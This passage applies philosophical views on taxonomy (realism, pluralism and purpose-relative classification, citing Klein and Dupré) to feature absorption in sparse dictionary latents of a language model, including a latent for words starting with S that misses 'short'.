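Klein asks whether two researchers really disagree if one treats face recognition as a distinct process and the other treats it as a specialised function of a broader system. Realists would say they do, because they think the mind has one correct taxonomy. Pluralists think several taxonomies can be equally valid. Klein cites the philosopher John Dupré's 1993 book *The Disorder of Things* for the argument that biology already has several overlapping taxonomies.

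Another view is that a taxonomy can be judged only relative to an explanatory purpose. Someone who holds this view would ask what each researcher wants to explain about face recognition before deciding whether either is wrong. Klein links the debate to wider questions about the goals of science and refers readers to Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) and Khalidi (2023). Klein is writing about human cognition, so applying these positions to latents is a further inference.

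A dictionary can have one category for the letter L or separate categories for "l" and "L". A realist would ask which of these the model uses, and the answer could be all of them, since one taxonomy can have several levels. A pluralist can accept both the single category and the pair, because they cover the same tokens and neither misclassifies any. If the right categories depend on the purpose, a study of spelling needs one and a study of capital letters needs two. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size that suits the task fits this last view, but it does not settle what the model itself contains.

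Absorption is harder to defend on any of these views. A realist would say that latent 6510 does not match the model's own category. Pluralism doesn't help much, because although two classifications can both be valid if each groups things by a shared property, the words that latent 6510 still covers need not share any property that "short" lacks. "Short" is an exception because another latent in the dictionary carries its first letter, and a different L0 might produce different exceptions.

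A pluralist could reply that the gap is useful because it lets the dictionary describe the same activations with fewer active latents. Grammar books similarly give a rule for the past tense that covers "walked" and list "went" separately, and nobody concludes that "went" is not a past tense. This is a fair defence of the dictionary as a whole, which still contains the information that "short" begins with S. But it doesn't justify the label on latent 6510, because we learn nothing from the exceptions about how the model spells.

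Not every gap is arbitrary in this way. The model itself seems to represent the first letter of the Indonesian "ber-" verbs weakly, which would explain why the latent for B misses them. Classifying those verbs separately could help explain the model's own mistakes, so people holding any of the three positions could accept it.
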